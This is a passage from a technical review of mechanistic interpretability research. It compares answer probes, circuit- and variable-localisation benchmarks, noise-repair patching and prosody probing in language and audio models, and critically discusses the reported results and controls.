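An answer probe can mislead even when the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that the probe may be detecting the option the model is about to mention. Reasoning text often weighs several options by name, and just before a name appears, the activation must contain the information the model needs to write it. If that option is also the final answer, the probe appears to have detected a decision when it may have detected only the next word.

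To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the next option named and another to predict the final answer, both at the same token. They kept only chains that ended in the right answer, and chose the token just before the model first named a wrong option, provided it had not yet named the right one. The two targets therefore always differed. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles in which every option appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer.

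With *K* options, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/*K* of the time. For the next option they used a stricter comparison of 1/(*K* − 1), because a probe could reach that level just by learning to rule out the right answer. Their measure is the difference between the two margins over guessing:

gap = [accuracy(next) − 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy(final) − 1/*K*]

| Model and task | Tokens tested | Next option (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) | Gap |
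|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The last row is weaker evidence. Only 61 suitable tokens came before the right answer on that task, so the researchers used a larger set in which the model might already have named the answer.

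In DecisionDepth, the probe's accuracy at reading Qwen3.5-4B's final answer peaked just before the model stated it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 0.857 one token before, and 0.389 two tokens after. Testing the probe only at the peak would have made it look like a good detector of decisions.

Several controls tested whether the probes were at fault. Accuracy on the next option fell to about chance when the probe was trained on shuffled labels or moved to a random token. The next option was readable from layer 20 of 32 onwards, not just at the last layer, while the final answer was not readable at any layer tested. To check the probe's sensitivity, the researchers added the correct option's embedding to the activations and retrained the probe. Accuracy on the final answer rose to 0.975 at full strength. At a thirtieth of that strength it was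 0.249, still above the 0.221 found without the addition.

The probe could therefore detect even a faint signal of the planted kind. But the model might represent its answer in some other form, and Han and colleagues do not claim that the information is absent. A late answer is also unsurprising on these puzzles, because Llama performed at chance when it had to answer without reasoning, so it probably made no early decision for the probe to find.

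The result was the opposite in a second setting, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and the probe read the whole prefix. The researchers again used only points where the next option differed from the final one. Across 467 questions at layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 0.628, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by only 0.230.

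Follow-up checks suggest this signal is real. The final-answer probe was 0.402 above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was not just detecting the correct answer. Copying the last option mentioned would have done much worse. The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because the next option keeps changing throughout a chain and is therefore harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same.

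The two settings differ in model, task, type of probe and choice of tokens, so nobody can yet say which difference reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the whole-prefix probes for the next option did not train reliably, so the comparison could not be made. They stress that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

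Their interventions also left the causal question open. Steering along the probe's direction failed its own check, since it changed none of 400 answers even when applied just before the model answered. In an exploratory test, they replaced the layer-20 state before one option's name with the state before another's. The next option named changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The model can evidently name a different option without changing its answer, though replacing the full state just before a name would be expected to change that name.

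Han and colleagues do not think their results contradict earlier reports of early answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that final answers were readable early in the chain on easy multiple-choice questions. In such settings the model rarely writes the letter of its answer before the conclusion, so an early reading is unlikely to reflect an upcoming mention of that letter. Han and colleagues instead chose tokens where a wrong option was about to appear. An answer can be readable early on easy questions even if a probe placed just before an option's name reads that name. But a high score for the final answer doesn't show when the model decided unless it holds up against the score for the next option at the same token.

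Among the other studies, the objection is weak for the tool probe applied before reasoning begins, because the model is about to write the opening of its reasoning, not its choice. The text-only baseline is the more important check for that probe. The objection is stronger at the end of a reasoning chain, where Mendi and Bent's score of 0.976 was measured very shortly before the decision token.

### One chain, several dates

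The following chain and all its readings are invented, as an illustration. The question is which of three products is largest: A (5 × 17), B (9 × 9) or C (6 × 15). The model writes six sentences and then answers C:

1. I'll work out each product.
2. A is 85.
3. B is 81, so A is ahead.
4. C is 90.
5. That makes C the largest.
6. B was only 81, so that holds.

Suppose a researcher forces an answer before the first sentence and after each one:

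| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | A | A | A | A | C | C | C |
| Probability of that answer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The forced answer becomes C after sentence 4 and stays C. Confidence also rises most at sentence 4, by 0.25. A stable-preference test that requires a probability of 0.88 places the decision at sentence 5 instead.

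If a probe is read at a single position just before each sentence that opens with an option's letter, it might output A, B, C and B before sentences 2, 3, 4 and 6. It first outputs C before the model has written the value of 6 × 15, only because "C" is the next word. If the researcher counts a reading as a commitment only when it never changes again, the same probe shows no commitment until after sentence 6 has begun.

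A whole-prefix probe could predict C, the last option, from the start if the last option was correct in 60% of its training questions. A text-only baseline would predict C for the same reason, so the time at which the probe first predicts C gives no information about the model.

Resampling could also place the decision at the start. If the model is good at multiplication, 97% of the continuations drawn before sentence 1 might end in C, even though the forced answer at that stage is still A. The final answer is then almost certain before the model has compared anything, just as the result of a long division is certain before anyone does it.

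Steering towards A throughout the chain might make the model write "C is 80" and answer A. The researcher would learn that the direction can change the result, but would have to steer one sentence at a time to find out where it acts.

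## Direct comparisons between the methods

When two methods place a computation in different layers or at different tokens, their results alone don't show which is right. Researchers can check a location directly only in a network they built with a known mechanism. In an ordinary language model, they can compare how well each method's results predict the effects of interventions.

### Networks with a known mechanism

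*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP blocks can do. Anyone with the program can check whether a method places a step in the correct layer. For example, if the program counts two kinds of token in one layer and compares the counts in the next, a method that places the comparison in the first of those layers is wrong.

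Compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that matter for this test. *Tracr* acknowledges limits in expressivity, efficiency and realism, and predicts that nobody will compile a full language model this way. A compiled network also has no training history, so it may not contain the backups and overlapping signals that make trained models hard to study.

*InterpBench* (2024) uses gradient descent to produce networks that more closely resemble a trained model. The training swaps activations between runs and adjusts the weights until each chosen component has the effect that a known algorithm predicts. A stricter version also trains the remaining components not to affect the output. The collection has 86 such networks. ACDC, the search that prunes one edge at a time, found the planted circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing. Its results were statistically indistinguishable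 from those of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which needs far less compute.

The strict training gives each network one correct circuit but discourages backup components like those in GPT-2 small. A good score on these networks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle redundancy. The planted circuits are also no finer than attention heads and MLPs, so they can't test methods that look for directions or learned features.

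*InterpBench* argues that a method which fails on its networks will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art models. If so, the networks would help rule out unreliable methods, even if passing proved little. The first large comparison across methods gives some reason to doubt this claim.

### Scoring circuits

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for circuits and another for variables. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two tracks share the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions.

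The circuit track starts from faithfulness. If *m* is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a counterfactual prompt, the faithfulness of circuit *C* is

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upward, so that no single cut-off decides the result. Two scores summarise them, with *k* as the share of edges kept:

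performance ratio = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

distance from the model = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

The scores favor different circuits because leaving out components that work against the right answer can push *f* above 1, which improves the performance ratio but increases the distance. A researcher who wants to know everything the model does on a task needs a circuit with a low distance.

The benchmark also includes a small planted network with six layers of four heads each, trained to do the name task using a simplified, known circuit. For this network, AUROC measures how reliably a method ranks true edges above the rest, and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives this score and the distance on three real cases. A lower distance is better.

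| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC) | Name task, GPT-2 | Name task, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
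| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution to whole nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Attribution and mask optimisation perform best, with the input version of EAP-IG doing best on average over both scores and all tasks. Information flow routes, which link components with similar vectors without intervention, do much worse on the real models. Circuits built from whole nodes also do badly, because including a node includes all its outgoing edges.

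Exact patching, which measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it, had the lowest distance on GPT-2 but surprisingly did worse than random on the planted circuit, scoring 0.28 where random would score 0.5. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Neither reason obviously explains a score so far below 0.5, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72. I would want to see how the ranking treated negative effects before giving this score much weight.

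Whatever the cause, the method failed on the planted network but worked on a trained one. Information flow routes did the opposite. They matched the input version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but fell far behind it elsewhere. Success at finding a planted circuit therefore looks like a poor guide to success on a language model, although the comparison is imperfect because AUROC scores the edges themselves, while the distance scores behaviour.

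The distance also measures location less well than it appears to. It weights all circuit sizes equally, so half the weight goes to circuits with more than half of the model's edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 5% of the edges and everything with 10% or more would still score about 0.07. Only small circuits would pin down a location, and they barely affect the score. The edges also have no token positions, so the track compares spatial resolution but does not test timing along the text.

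### Scoring variables

In the second track, a method has to find a part of an activation that carries one variable of a proposed algorithm. The score is again how often swapping that part between runs produces the answer the algorithm predicts, except in the name task, which uses a different measure. Distributed alignment search learns a subspace for the variable. The other main methods learn a mask that selects which units to swap from a ready-made set. Depending on the method, these units are the residual stream's own coordinates (which the benchmark calls neurons), principal components, or the latents of public sparse autoencoders.

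These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The continent variable comes from RAVEL, an extra task on facts about cities.

| Method | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask over coordinates | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask over principal components | 53% (74%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
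| Mask over autoencoder latents | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

Alignment search performs best, as expected, because it is the only method that can fit its units to the variable. Comparing the masks is more informative, because they all get the same supervision and differ only in what they can select. Masks over autoencoder latents do no better than masks over raw coordinates, and usually do slightly worse.

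The result doesn't show that single coordinates are meaningful, since a mask can combine hundreds of them. It may also reflect something the dictionaries missed, because the swaps keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error from the original run and so don't change any part of the variable in that error.

The best-scoring subspaces can be large. Mueller and colleagues let alignment search use an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions for the city facts (512 in Llama) and half for the letter of the answer. The score does not reward smaller subspaces, so a high score shows that the variable can be separated from the others in the test, but is weaker evidence of how small a region holds it.

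The multiple-choice task shows what alignment search, the finer method, adds to timing. In Gemma-2 2B, it found the position of the right option first at that option's letter, in the middle layers, and later at the last token. Whole-state patches could not track the answer's letter in the same way, because the state also encodes the option's position. They succeeded at the last token of the last layer, where success is guaranteed.

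The methods compared here failed most clearly on the carry. None found a subspace where intervening reliably changed the answer as a change in the carry should, although Yan's linear probes read carries almost perfectly by layer 19 in a closely related Llama model. The prompts and models differ, but the results don't contradict each other, because a probe can read a carry that the model doesn't use. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it nonlinearly.

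### The 2025 shared task

Anyone can submit a method to the benchmark, and a 2025 shared task invited submissions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. Averaging the scores of several methods improved results, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign across resamples of the data. A method that scores whole paths, and so has finer causal resolution than any edge method, matched the best distance on GPT-2 (0.02), but its distance on the same task in Qwen was 0.57.

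One team entered the variable track with two extensions of alignment search. The simpler one adds a tanh function, and the other adds both a tanh function and a small neural network. In Llama, the simpler version raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, for its country from 58% to 70%, and for its language from 63% to 72%. Gains on the multiple-choice task were small. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary alignment search.

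Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear map can find variables that the model lacks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues raised the general form of this objection. Two results make it less worrying here. The version with the extra network did about the same as the simpler one, so added flexibility doesn't explain the higher scores. The carry score also didn't rise, although a map that could find any variable, whether or not the model has it, should have been able to find the carry. Neither result replaces the missing control of running the same maps on an untrained model.

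### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute, and partly for this reason the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple baselines could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, though it does not rule out uses elsewhere.

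This is good evidence about which tool to choose for a monitor, but it is little evidence about where or when a model recognises harmful intent, because the test measures only whether the detector classifies new prompts correctly. A probe can outperform an autoencoder because it adds up many weak cues that the model never combines, or because the autoencoder's dictionary splits the concept or leaves part of it in the reconstruction error. The benchmark's variable track is more relevant to claims about location, since it tests latents by intervening on them.

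### Early repairs and late signs of failure

A few typos can make a model fail a maths problem that it would otherwise solve. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) examined which layers are responsible and found that the answer depended on the method.

They first ran each problem with and without errors such as typos, and measured how far the two runs diverged at each layer:

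divergence(*l*) = 1 − cos(*h*(clean, *l*), *h*(noisy, *l*))

where each *h* is an average over the tokens. They then compared problems that the errors had broken with problems that the model still solved. In Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, the two groups looked alike through layer 14 for most kinds of error. The difference peaked at layers 28–32, at roughly half a standard deviation. Patching pointed to the other end of the network. When the researchers copied a clean state into the noisy run, they rescued the most failures at layers 1–8. In Llama-3-8B, patching worked best at layer 1, and the sign of failure again appeared late.

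The two results are compatible, because patching shows where a repair can still prevent the failure, while the divergence shows where failing runs start to look different from successful ones. A run that ends in a wrong answer has to differ from the clean run by the end, so the late divergence may be a consequence of the failure. The divergence also isn't a probe reading, because computing it requires the clean run.

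The design would also produce part of the early patching peak. A patch at one layer cleans the layers above it but leaves those below it noisy. Each token the model then generates attends to the prompt at every layer, so if the patch covers the prompt's tokens, an early patch leaves far fewer noisy states for the generated tokens to attend to.

The controls limit the claim further. Restoring the clean states at every layer should recreate the clean run and rescue every failure. This rescued 100% of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but at most 67% in the other three models of the main panel. Labiosa and colleagues had set a minimum of 80%, so they treat the results for those three models as exploratory. The shortfall may arise because typos change how the tokenizer splits words, which would misalign positions in the two prompts. The two remaining curves are based on 50 and 100 pairs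 of prompts.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed with 85%, but its best single layer was 23 of 48. Patches in the first third of its layers rescued 73.1% of failures and those in the middle third rescued 71.1%, so the evidence against late layers is stronger than the evidence for early ones. Patching in random noise instead of the clean state also rescued 20.5% of failures, which is unexpectedly high.

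Labiosa and colleagues make a stronger claim, that patching works less well in layers where divergence is larger, with rank correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation is based on the equivalent of three to five independent layers. In Llama, divergence grows with depth while patching gets less effective, and any rising trend and any falling trend would correlate negatively. The Phi-3.5 correlation is harder to understand because they describe divergence as large in the early layers, where patching also works best. One would expect a positive correlation from that, unless the early spike covers only a layer or two.

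They also trained small adapters (low-rank additions to the weights) in five-layer windows to see where a lasting repair would work. Adapters near the end were the least harmful, with gains of about one percentage point at most. The paper concludes that the layers flagged by the diagnostics are the worst places for an adapter. Its Phi-3.5 results don't fit that conclusion well. Adapters in layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered accuracy on noisy problems by 1.4 and 0.9 points, while those in layers 10–14 lowered it by 5.3. The results better support a narrower conclusion, similar to what Hase and colleagues found for fact editing, that knowing where a restored state helps does not tell a researcher which weights to train.

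### Readable but underused prosody

Prosody is the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, which can make the same words a question or a statement. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether four models that take audio input use prosody. Their eleven usable combinations of model and dataset covered question intonation and emotion in recordings with matched wording.

In late layers, a logit lens at the answer position could read the right category in eight of the eleven combinations, with an AUROC of at least 0.81. The test of how much the models used prosody compared three conditions: the transcript alone, the audio, and the transcript with the prosody described in words. If a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 40% from the audio and 80% with the description, the audio has recovered a third of the gain that the description provides. On question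 intonation, three models recovered 30–36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered nothing and called every clip a statement, although a linear probe could separate questions from statements perfectly. By this measure, seven of the eleven combinations had readable prosody that the model underused.

The lens and the answers can disagree in this way without either measurement being wrong, because AUROC depends only on how the clips are ranked. Suppose the log-odds of "question" over "statement" are −1 for every question and −3 for every statement. The lens ranks the clips perfectly, but the model still answers "statement" every time. Prosody would have shifted the answer scores by 2, too little to overcome a constant bias toward "statement".

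Interventions showed that the readable layer can affect the answer. Peng and Nuchged added the average difference between two categories to the state at the answer position, and the answer scores moved in the expected direction in all 18 two-way tests. Swapping in the state from a recording of the opposite category also worked in both directions. With enough steering, the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised rose from 36.6% to 100%.

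That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that calls every clip angry also scores 100%. Some clips from the other category also switched labels, and the researchers describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a selective recovery of the right one. The same caution applies to their sparse autoencoder results, where pushing 33 to 102 latents was enough in 17 of the 18 tests. The benchmark's variable track is a stricter test of latents, because its swaps must also leave the answer unchanged when the variable is irrelevant.

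For DeSTA2.5-Audio on one emotion dataset, the most readable layer was the last of 32, where replacing the state at the answer position necessarily determines the answer scores. The interventions therefore show that these states can change the answer, but not how much the prosody in them contributes to the answer in an unedited run. Comparing the final log-odds for questions and statements in unedited runs would show whether the prosodic signal is lost before the output or reaches it but is outweighed.
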